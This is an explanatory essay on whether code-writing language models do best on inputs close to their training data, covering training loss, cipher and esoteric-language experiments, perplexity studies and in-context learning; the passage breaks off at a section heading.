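# Do language models write code best when the input resembles their training data?

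## How code models are trained, and what "close to the training data" can mean

A code model is a language model that writes programs. It learns mainly by predicting existing text and code, and many engineers conclude that it works best on requests that resemble what it learned from. People who use an unusual programming language, a private library or odd naming conventions need to know if this is true to decide whether to change their code to suit the model.

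A Python program can read some numbers and print them in order with one line: `print(*sorted(map(int, input().split())))`. Brainfuck has only eight one-character commands, which move along a strip of memory cells, change their values, loop, read and print. The programmer has to build everything else from those. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on this task and 79 others. All four models with tabulated Python results could sort the numbers in Python, but none of the five could do it in Brainfuck, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

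The failure has at least two possible causes, because Brainfuck is both rare and laborious by design. The failure also depends on how the model has to work. A follow-up paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The best agent solved 79 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code.

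### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. The tool that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, reflects the kind of text its makers had in mind. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. They found that a tokenizer made for ordinary prose wasted many tokens on the blank space in programs. Adding tokens for runs of spaces let them represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

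The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how training uses these probabilities. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average. The model always receives the true preceding text during training, but when it generates a program it receives its own earlier output, so a wrong function name in line two becomes part of the input for line three.

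The average loss is called cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

E_p[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution the text comes from, q is the model's distribution, and E_p is an average over text drawn from p. The entropy, H(p), is the average of −log p. It measures the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew p exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q). It measures the extra loss due to differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The identity follows from writing −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and averaging both terms.

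Suppose programmers name the argument of a sorting function `xs` half the time and `items` the other half, while the model gives `xs` a probability of 0.8 and `items` 0.2. The entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.22, which add up to a loss of 0.92 after rounding. Better training could remove the 0.22, but no amount of training could remove the 0.69, because programmers vary in which name they choose.

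Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. For this example, the model's perplexity is 2.5, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the lowest possible value is 2. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because perplexity depends on how many tokens a text contains.

For a language model, the divergence is an average over contexts, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes it. A context that makes up one ten-thousandth of the training text gets one ten-thousandth of the weight, so even very bad prediction there, with a divergence of 5, adds only 0.0005 to the total. If users supply inputs from another distribution r, the loss on them is H(r) + KL(r‖q), and training never directly reduced KL(r‖q). That term could still be small if what the model learned from common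 contexts carries over to rare ones, but the algebra alone doesn't show whether it does.

### The naturalness of software

The idea that code is predictable enough for this kind of learning predates today's models. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) argued that programming languages allow great complexity, but the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive. Most programmers could complete a line that starts with `for(i=0;i<10`, for example. They tested this idea with n-gram models, which count how often each token follows the few before it. On English, the loss levelled off a little under 8 bits per token, a perplexity of roughly 250. On ten Java projects it was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits, a perplexity below 4.

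To check whether Java's strict grammar alone explained the difference, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's. Applications of the same type, such as web or mail programs, also resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Even in 2012, with models that did little more than count token sequences, closeness to the training data measurably affected prediction at the level of individual projects.

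*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) later named this the naturalness hypothesis. Predictable code is somewhat more likely to be correct, but it can still be wrong. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reports that language models assign lower probability to code that was rare or absent in their training data, and also to code with bugs. A line with low probability may therefore be buggy or just unusual.

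### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, with books, academic papers and code added. The mix greatly affects how well the model writes code. Chen and colleagues made Codex by taking GPT-3, a general model, and training it further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the code-hosting site. On their test of 164 short problems, GPT-3 solved none at the first attempt and Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-J, a general model whose training text was 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%, about the same as a version of Codex one-twentieth its size. Further training on correct, self-contained functions, the form the test required, raised Codex's score to 37.7%.

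Post-training comes next, and Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of it. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, again by predicting tokens. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people preferred when comparing two.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training makes successful attempts more probable. At this stage the model learns from its own output on problems that the developer chose, and no web crawl contains that text. Training rewards programs that pass the tests, whether or not a person would have written them that way, so the cross-entropy identity no longer describes what training minimises.

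For this reason, "training distribution" has to mean the whole mix of text, code and tasks from every stage, treated as a probability distribution from which examples are drawn. A language could be scarce on the public web but common in post-training if a developer thought it worthwhile to generate exercises in it. Sharma and Chopra chose their languages partly because nobody has a commercial reason to generate such exercises. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs a model receives in use.

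### Four kinds of resemblance

An input can be close to the training distribution in one respect and far from it in another. Take a function of a sort that every code model has met many times:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

Surface resemblance concerns names, wording, order and layout. Renaming the function `qx` and its argument `v7` makes the text odd but doesn't change what the program does. Content resemblance concerns the algorithm and the subject matter. If a shop charges half price for every third item, the body becomes `return sum(p / 2 if i % 3 == 2 else p for i, p in enumerate(prices))`. The names and layout are ordinary, but few programs contain that rule. A model that fails after the renaming probably depends on wording, whereas one that fails on the discount may do so simply because the problem is harder.

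Source resemblance is how closely the code's language, library or repository matches those in the training data. With a company's private library, for example, the same sum might be written as `ledger.fold(prices, ledger.ADD)`. If the library appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, the model has no information about what arguments `fold` takes, even if it handles addition well.

How closely code resembles the training data can depend on whether it was written before or after the developer collected that data. The Python library pandas used to add a row to a table with `df.append(row)`, but version 2.0 removed that method in 2023. A model whose training data ends in 2022 is likely to write this call because it appears often in that data, and the program will crash with version 2.0 or later.

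Researchers have classified these differences in other ways. *CodeS* (2022) distinguishes shifts in task, programmer, time, token frequency and concrete syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser finds in a program. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) omits task, adds programming language, and counts changes to library interfaces as shifts in time. Its definition requires the task to stay the same while the code changes, so it excludes differences in content. Shifts in tokens and syntax trees belong mostly to the surface category, and shifts in programmer and language to the source category.

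In practice, a task usually changes in several ways at once. Moving the sorting task from Python to Brainfuck keeps the problem statement the same but changes the language and every visible feature of the answer, and makes the answer far longer and more fragile. A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show which of these changes caused it.

### Measuring success and measuring closeness

Researchers used to score generated code by how much of its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that this works badly. Many different programs can do the same job, and incorrect programs from their model often matched the reference text better than correct ones did. They instead ran each program on test inputs and checked its outputs. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

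The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for a task, they generate n attempts, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. For pass@1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a model that passes on 50 of 200 attempts scores 0.25, and the benchmark result is the average over tasks. The choice of k makes a large difference: Codex went from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred.

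A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Tests also measure something different from the training loss. Writing `<` where the program needs `<=` may hardly change the probability of the text, but it can make the program fail a test.

Closeness is harder to measure than success because the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to use proxies. Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. Tagging is optional, so the counts are too low, and they leave out post-training. The counts separate Python from the rest, but they do not reliably predict which rare languages models handle better. Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid, had 86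 repositories and a best score of 11.2%, while Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, had 125 repositories and a score of zero.

The date a task was written is a cleaner proxy, since a task written after the training data were complete cannot be in the data, although a very similar one can. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems. Once HumanEval was public, however, it could enter later models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

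Perplexity is the closest thing to a direct measurement, at least for models whose output probabilities are available. But it combines the two terms of the identity. Repetitive boilerplate has low entropy, so it will score well even if the training data contained little of it. An inventive program can score badly even if the model was trained on plenty of code in the same language.

Another method measures how small edits to a question affect a model's performance. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions step by step and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps, on the theory that memorised answers fail suddenly while general skill declines gradually. One result suggests that the method can detect memorisation, since StarCoder, an open model, had sensitivity scores as high as 0.8 on APPS, a problem set in its training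 data. They acknowledge, however, that a model may also be sensitive because it never learned the underlying material.

There are three competing accounts of how code models behave across these kinds of resemblance. The closeness view is that accuracy is highest where the training data were plentiful and falls as inputs become less like them. The context view is that the files, examples and documentation in the prompt determine what the model writes, so good context can make up for sparse training data. The procedural view is that models learn general methods, such as how to sort a list or trace a loop, and can apply them in forms absent from their training data.

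## The case that accuracy follows closeness to the training data

The argument for closeness starts from the training loss, which weights each context by how often it occurs. Suppose a change to a model's weights would lower the loss by 0.01 per token on ordinary Python, which makes up a tenth of the training text, but raise it by 1 per token on an obscure configuration language that makes up one ten-thousandth. The average loss would fall by 0.001 because of Python and rise by 0.0001 because of the other language, a net drop of 0.0009. Training would therefore push the weights in that direction, even though the model would become far worse at the obscure language.

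What the model learns from Python may also help with the obscure language, so not every improvement involves this trade-off. But when improving at one language would make the model worse at the other, training favors Python, the more common one.

When a request leaves some doubt about the right answer, next-token training rewards guessing whatever is most common, because that keeps the average loss low. So a programmer who asks for something unusual may get the usual thing instead. The risk grows as the request becomes vaguer or the usual thing becomes more dominant in the training data.

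### How a common answer can override a request

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, put this argument in terms of Bayes' rule. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) For a given input,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) P(output)

P(output), the prior, is how probable the output is before anyone looks at the input. P(input | output), the likelihood, is how probable the input would be if that output were the right one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we get the final probabilities by multiplying the two for each candidate output and scaling the results to add up to one.

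Take a request for the median of a list. A list with an even number of items has two middle values, and the usual convention is to average them. A less common one is to return the lower of the two:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2   # usual: average them

def median_low(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[(len(s) - 1) // 2]                # unusual: take the lower
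```

Suppose, with invented figures, that the averaging version is 20 times as common in the training data. A user asks for "the middle reading from the sensor", a phrase five times as likely to come from someone who wants an actual reading as from someone who wants an average. The odds in favour of averaging are 20 × 1/5, or 4 to 1, so averaging gets a probability of 0.8, and a user who wants an actual reading will probably get the wrong function. If the wording were 100 times as likely to come from someone who wants the lower value, the odds would be 20 × 1/100, or 1 to 5, and the unusual version would get 0.83. The unusual version becomes the more likely one when the wording favours it by more than 20 to 1, because averaging is 20 times as common.

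The switch can be sharper in practice than these probabilities suggest. Many developers run models at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time. At that setting, a model with these odds would compute an average for every vague request and for no clear ones.

The argument so far is hardly controversial, because a person would also guess the usual meaning of a vague request. McCoy and colleagues also apply it to tasks with only one correct answer. If the user adds the example `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2`, averaging is ruled out, because it would give 2.5. An ideal reader would give averaging a likelihood of zero, so its frequency wouldn't matter. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. If the wrong answer keeps some likelihood, its frequency in the training data still makes the model more likely to choose it.

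McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained to predict text will tend to behave as if it carried out this multiplication, not that a language model does so internally. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the correct answer is improbable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter less than that of the output, because it matters only when the task depends on something the model had to learn about that particular input, while the probability of the output matters whenever the answer is at all uncertain.

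### The cipher experiments

To test these predictions, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, eleven tasks, most of which a short program could do. One was decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide hints and spoilers on internet forums. It appears about 60 times as often in internet text as a shift of 2, which is no harder to decode.

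They also varied the probability of the decoded sentence. The most probable set contained 100 sentences from a news site. For the middle set, they used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones, matched for length in letters and tokens. They made the least probable set by shuffling most of the words in those sentences. The decoding procedure was the same for all three sets.

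GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one. It also did worse on rare tasks. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts a letter-counting task in which GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

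The errors fit the Bayesian account. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned the coded form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent English with the right number of words, and its first four words are the same lengths as those in the original. GPT-4 evidently recovered some information from the cipher and filled in the rest with common English. A model that couldn't decode at all might have produced random letters.

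These percentages are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. McCoy and colleagues also tested it with plain requests, and asking it to work step by step would have raised its scores. They explicitly argued only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. They left the effects of instruction tuning for later work.

### Reasoning models and later tests

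A year later, the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored much higher than the earlier models but was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. On the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

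The effect of task rarity shrank much more. On the original tests, o1-preview did about as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones. This could mean that rarity no longer mattered or that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference. To find out, McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model was then clearly better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, the accuracy gap between a shift of 13 and a shift of 12 also returned when the decoded sentences were less probable.

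A model may generate more tokens on a less familiar task even when its accuracy barely changes. o1-preview scored 100% when it built acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it generated far more tokens for the second-letter version. Someone using a coding model may therefore first notice unfamiliarity as a slower and more expensive answer, and only on harder tasks as a wrong one. McCoy and colleagues suggested that running Python code might remove the remaining sensitivity to familiarity, because ordinary program execution involves no probabilistic judgement.

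Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a similar experiment on six other models. They tested shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, of which 3 is the most common in web text. GPT-4o handled 82% of English texts correctly at a shift of 3, 40% at 6 and 34% at 9. On nonsense words it scored 16%, 20% and 18%, so the familiar shift gave no advantage. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o may have memorised the coded forms of some English words, which would explain why it did best when both the shift and the words were familiar. The evidence comes almost entirely from GPT-4o, because most of the other models scored zero throughout.

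In one variation, Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write out a table matching each letter to its coded form before answering. Nearly all the tables were in the required format, and their letters were correct. Yet only 10% of its answers for English texts were right at a shift of 6, compared with 80% at a shift of 3. The model could produce the rule for the rare task but couldn't apply it reliably, so a gap between common and rare tasks doesn't have to mean that the model has failed to learn the rule.

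*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured the prior more directly by giving three small open models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model would have given all 26 the same probability, but none of the three did. Google's two Gemma models gave more probability to small shifts, and the larger of them put much of its probability on a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama model spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to larger shifts.

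These results support the idea that models fall back on a default when the input is uninformative. But the default differed among the three models, even though all had learned from large amounts of text, so a count of how often each shift appears on the web would not have predicted every model's default.

### Removing part of the training data

The cipher studies had to estimate how common each task was in training. In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead changed the training data. They fine-tuned four pretrained code models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which means they trained the models further on a particular task. The two tasks were writing code from a description and fixing bugs.

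Before each fine-tuning run, the researchers removed a group of similar programs that made up about 3% of the examples. In some runs they removed all the programs within a narrow range of lengths, in others all those that contained a particular language element, such as `true`, and in others a cluster of programs with similar meanings, as measured by another model's internal representations. They then tested the model on the kind of program they had removed. In further runs they put back half of the removed examples, about 1.5% of the data.

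They also compared two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains new ones, fewer than 1% as many. The results below are for CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters, on writing code from descriptions. A score of 100% means the model did as well on those programs as it did after fine-tuning on the complete data.

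| Examples removed | Full, all removed | Full, half restored | LoRA, all removed | LoRA, half restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs of intermediate length | 50% | 76% | 71% | 96% |
| Shortest or longest programs | 5% | 77% | 26% | 102% |
| Programs with a certain language element | 48% | 67% | 69% | 79% |
| Programs with similar meanings | 40% | 66% | 56% | 84% |

Experiments that remove part of the training data are stronger evidence for the closeness view than a correlation, because the experimenters controlled what differed between runs. Removing a small, specific part of the data greatly reduced performance on that kind of program, and restoring half of it recovered much of the loss. Even Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, kept only 24% of its performance on the shortest and longest programs. Performance generally fell less on bug fixing, where the input already contains most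 of the answer. The exception was removing a language element, which left CodeT5+ with 21% of its usual performance after full fine-tuning.

The scoring probably exaggerates the effect. Hajipour and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference program token for token. A model whose fine-tuning examples never contained `true` might write an equivalent program without it, which would count as a failure. The percentages also start from a low base, because CodeT5+ matched only about a quarter of the reference programs in the full test set even with all the data.

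The drop for programs of intermediate length is surprising, since slightly shorter and slightly longer programs stayed in the training data. One possible explanation is that removing the intermediate programs also removed near-duplicates of test items, which would usually be about the same length as the items themselves. If so, the drop occurred partly because the model could no longer recall those near-duplicates.

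The models' pretraining data also included similar code, so the experiment changed only their most recent training and made no kind of program wholly new to them. That makes the size of the drops more striking, but it also means the drops may partly reflect fine-tuning overwriting earlier skills. The results are little evidence of what happens when a language or library is missing from every stage of training.

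### Perplexity as a predictor of success

Few developers can retrain a model with some of the data removed, but perplexity is much easier to obtain. If low perplexity indicates closeness to the training data, the closeness view predicts better results on low-perplexity inputs.

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues tested this on different wordings of the same request. They wrote a few prompts for each task and expanded them to roughly a hundred or more with automatic paraphrasing and translation. They measured the perplexity of each prompt combined with its input text, excluding the answer, and averaged it over 1,000 examples. They used four open models, Bloom and three sizes of OPT.

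The wording of a prompt made a large difference to accuracy. When the largest OPT model classified news stories, it was 41% accurate with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% accurate with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for this task, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, meaning that more predictable prompts tended to do better. When the task was translating single words into nine languages, the correlations between perplexity and the score the model gave the correct translation were −0.44 to −0.48.

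The relationship did not hold for film reviews, where the same OPT model gave the correct label a higher score when the prompt was less predictable, with a correlation of 0.35. Gonen and colleagues also replaced the human-written prompts with the three that had the lowest perplexity. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points with the largest OPT model and 2.3 points with Bloom, but Bloom's accuracy on news classification fell by 12.5 points.

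Familiarity might not cause higher accuracy even where the two are strongly correlated. The better news prompt also describes the task more precisely, since it asks for a label. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's training data for 108 news prompts and found only nine, too few to compare frequency with accuracy directly. None of their tasks involved writing code.

Evidence from code counts against the claim that accuracy follows closeness to the training data. On HumanEval problems translated into 18 other programming languages, a later version of Codex had its highest pass rate in JavaScript, slightly but not significantly above Python. Yet of the eleven languages with published perplexity figures for Codex, JavaScript and TypeScript had the highest. Across those languages, perplexity did not correlate strongly with the share of problems solved, even though Codex generally did better in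 widely used languages. The perplexity figures probably came from an older version of Codex, which weakens the comparison.

A larger study casts doubt on the link between perplexity and the amount of training data. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of 18 models on code in 14 languages. Shell scripts had the highest perplexity for every model, while Java, Go and C# were among the lowest. For the LLaMA family, they could estimate the share of training projects that used each language. JavaScript had the largest share but only middling perplexity, and share correlated only weakly with perplexity (r = −0.14, p = 0.62). The rank correlation was stronger (−0.44) but also not statistically significant. With only 14 languages, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

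Other features of the languages seemed to matter more. Strongly typed languages, which make programmers state what kind of value each variable holds, tended to have lower perplexity than scripting languages. Kotti and colleagues also found lower perplexity in newer languages. Java's low perplexity may be due largely to its required boilerplate, which is easy to predict whether or not the model can solve the problem. A short shell script involves more decisions per token, which may make it harder to predict.

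Gonen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by changing only the wording of the task. Perplexity is therefore a more reasonable guide when comparing a model's performance on two phrasings of a task than when comparing its proficiency in two programming languages.

### What engineers mean by "on distribution"

Some software engineers use this argument to choose their tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is written largely in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, and React, a popular library for building interfaces. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with members of the team, reports that the team chose these technologies because they were "on distribution" for the Claude model. Claude would be writing much of the code, so the team wanted tools it already used well.

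Orosz explains "on distribution" as what the model already knows how to do, and "off distribution" as what it isn't good at. Those meanings make it true by definition that models do better on distribution. The claim is factual only if the term refers to what was in the training data. The team's choice of TypeScript shows what experienced engineers expected, but they didn't build the same program in a rarer language to compare the results. TypeScript also has advantages that don't depend on how often it appears in training data, such as a compiler that reports many mistakes before the program runs.

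Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has since made a stronger claim. In Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, he said coding was essentially solved for codebases that resemble what models saw in training, such as those in React and TypeScript. He expected the same to be true of most mainstream codebases within months. On this view, closeness to the training data matters, but the range of code that is close enough keeps growing.

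The default choices of coding agents fit the Bayesian argument well. In the tests for Amplifying's *how ai coding agents choose your stack*, Claude Code repeatedly chose the same popular JavaScript tools when the request left the choice open. Its preferences also changed over time, for instance from the testing tool Jest to the newer Vitest. Amplifying attributes both patterns to training data, which is plausible. A prior should have the most influence on such open requests, because they contain almost no evidence for any particular tool. But the results provide little evidence about how well the agent works once a user has named a different tool.

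In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison draws the same distinction from his own experience. He had expected coding agents to push him towards well-established technology, but found that they didn't seem to affect his choices. This is only one developer's account, but it is relevant to someone with an unusual codebase, where a human has already chosen technology the model would not have picked.

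Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, applied the closeness argument to the way agents use outside services. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing tools to a model. Normally the model writes a structured message that names a tool and its inputs, and the software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes a system that instead converts the tool descriptions into TypeScript functions. The model writes a program that calls those functions, which runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system.

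They report that agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, in this form. They attribute this to models having seen code from millions of real projects but only a limited number of tool calls, which developers invented for training. They compare ordinary tool calling to asking Shakespeare to write a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons.

Code Mode also changes how much work the model does. Suppose an agent has to find the warmest of twenty cities. With ordinary tool calls, it requests each city's weather and reads all twenty results before comparing them. With Code Mode, it can write a loop that makes the requests, compares the temperatures and prints one name. Varda and Pai point out that this saves time and tokens. It also gives the model fewer chances to copy a number incorrectly. The typed functions and their comments may also be easier to use than the original descriptions,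 regardless of what was in the training data.

Varda and Pai publish no success rates, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed. A fairer test of their explanation would use tasks that need only a single call and give the model the same documentation in both formats. Any remaining advantage for TypeScript would be better evidence that familiarity helps. That advantage could disappear as developers add more tool use to post-training.

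### What the training loss leaves open

The argument from the loss has a gap, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions in contexts that occur in the training data. If every cipher in the training set were rot-13, one model could learn a table of 26 letter pairs, while another learned to shift each letter by whatever number the instructions specify. Both would predict the training text perfectly and have the same loss. Given a shift of 2, the model with the table would fail on every message, while the other would decode them all.

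Real training data are less extreme, because they contain some examples of most shifts. But if those examples are rare, the difference in loss between the two models is tiny. The architecture, the optimisation method and whatever else in the data rewards a general rule then help determine which of the two models results from training. Ku and colleagues make a related distinction, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. The training objective specifies the problem, but researchers have to study the trained model to discover the procedure.

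The Bayesian argument has a similar limit. In the median example, the usual version was more probable when the model treated the request as 5-to-1 evidence for the unusual one, but less probable when the evidence was 100 to 1. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how well the model interprets instructions. A model that interprets them better can therefore get an unusual request right without training on more unusual programs. This may partly explain why o1-preview did so much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks while remaining sensitive to improbable answers.

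SimSCOOD shows that the fine-tuning method can also affect how well a model handles programs missing from its fine-tuning data. Hajipour and colleagues trained two versions of the same pretrained CodeT5+, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. With all the fine-tuning data, the first matched 24.95% of the reference programs and the second matched 24.70%. When they removed the programs that contained a particular language element from the data for both, the fully fine-tuned model kept 48% of its performance on those programs and the LoRA model kept 69%. Neither the list of missing programs nor the scores on familiar ones would have predicted which model would do better. Hajipour and colleagues attribute the difference to LoRA's frozen weights, which preserved more of what the model had learned in pretraining.

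## The case that the surrounding context decides what the model writes

When a model writes a program, it continues a text that might include the user's request, the open file, other project files and a few examples. According to the context view, this text determines which part of the training distribution the model imitates, and that part may contain good or bad code. Public repositories contain many careless programs, and a program that starts carelessly usually continues that way, so a model that predicts such text well will follow careless code with more careless code.

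### Inferring the source of a text

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples or documents in its input, with no change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) begins with a prompt that has "Albert Einstein was German" on one line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on the next, and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it on this exercise. The researchers propose that pretraining rewards a model for inferring what kind of document its input is. Biographies often give a name and then a nationality, and the two examples reveal that pattern.

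Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts that could have produced the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

The last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. When concepts vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

The same formula applies to code quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful programmers wrote 70% of the training data and careless ones wrote 30%. Careful programmers put a bug in 2% of their functions, and careless ones in 20%. With no code in the prompt, the predicted bug rate is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.07. If the user then supplies three lines, each with a likelihood of 0.2 under the careful source and 0.6 under the careless one, the careful source gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.0056 and the careless source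 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.0648. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights give the careless source a probability of 0.92, which raises the predicted bug rate to about 0.19. Even bug-free lines could have this effect if they contain vague variable names and careless programmers use such names more often.

Each line multiplies the odds by three, so three lines multiply them by 27, enough to outweigh the 20-to-1 default in the median example. Real lines from one file overlap in what they reveal about its author, so the odds would grow more slowly. Still, the evidence accumulates as the prompt gets longer, while the prior remains fixed after training.

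A prompt made of examples is unlike ordinary text. Biographies, for instance, rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, for a simplified training distribution, predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept they share to outweigh the confusion from these jumps. So a prompt can look unlike the training data and still work if it points clearly to something the model has learned. But the proof assumes that the model fitted the training data exactly and that those data contained the concept, so it does not cover tasks that depend on a new concept.

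Large models also may not follow the formula closely. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that other researchers tested a rule that any Bayesian learner must obey when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Under this rule, the learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. Language models broke the rule. The formula is therefore a rough guide to what context does, but it probably doesn't describe the model's internal calculation.

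### Copying from the context

Models can also follow their context more literally. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a kind of head that continues repeated sequences: if token B came after token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. Suppose that a file already contains this code:

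```python
try:
    load(path)
except:
    pass
```

A bare `except:` catches every error, including ones the programmer never foresaw, so it is usually better to name the expected error. Further down the file, the model has just written another `except`. Copying then takes three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, one head has added information to each token about the token before it. The colon in the existing code therefore carries the information that it follows `except`.
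2. In a later layer, the induction head matches the new `except` against that information and attends to the colon.
3. The induction head raises the probability of a colon as the next token, which makes a second bare `except:` more likely.

This process doesn't depend on how often the two tokens occurred together in training. It can repeat a mistake, or the name of a function from a private library, as readily as a common Python keyword. This gives the context view a way to explain how models use names that no training file contained.

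Researchers test what induction heads contribute by disabling them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this using artificial token sequences that a model could learn only from the prompt. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

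However, larger models probably do not learn a task from examples by copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples. Disabling only the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Induction heads mattered more for how much prediction improved between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training. The example-based tasks all used natural language, so the relative importance of the two kinds of heads in code is uncertain.

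### What examples contribute

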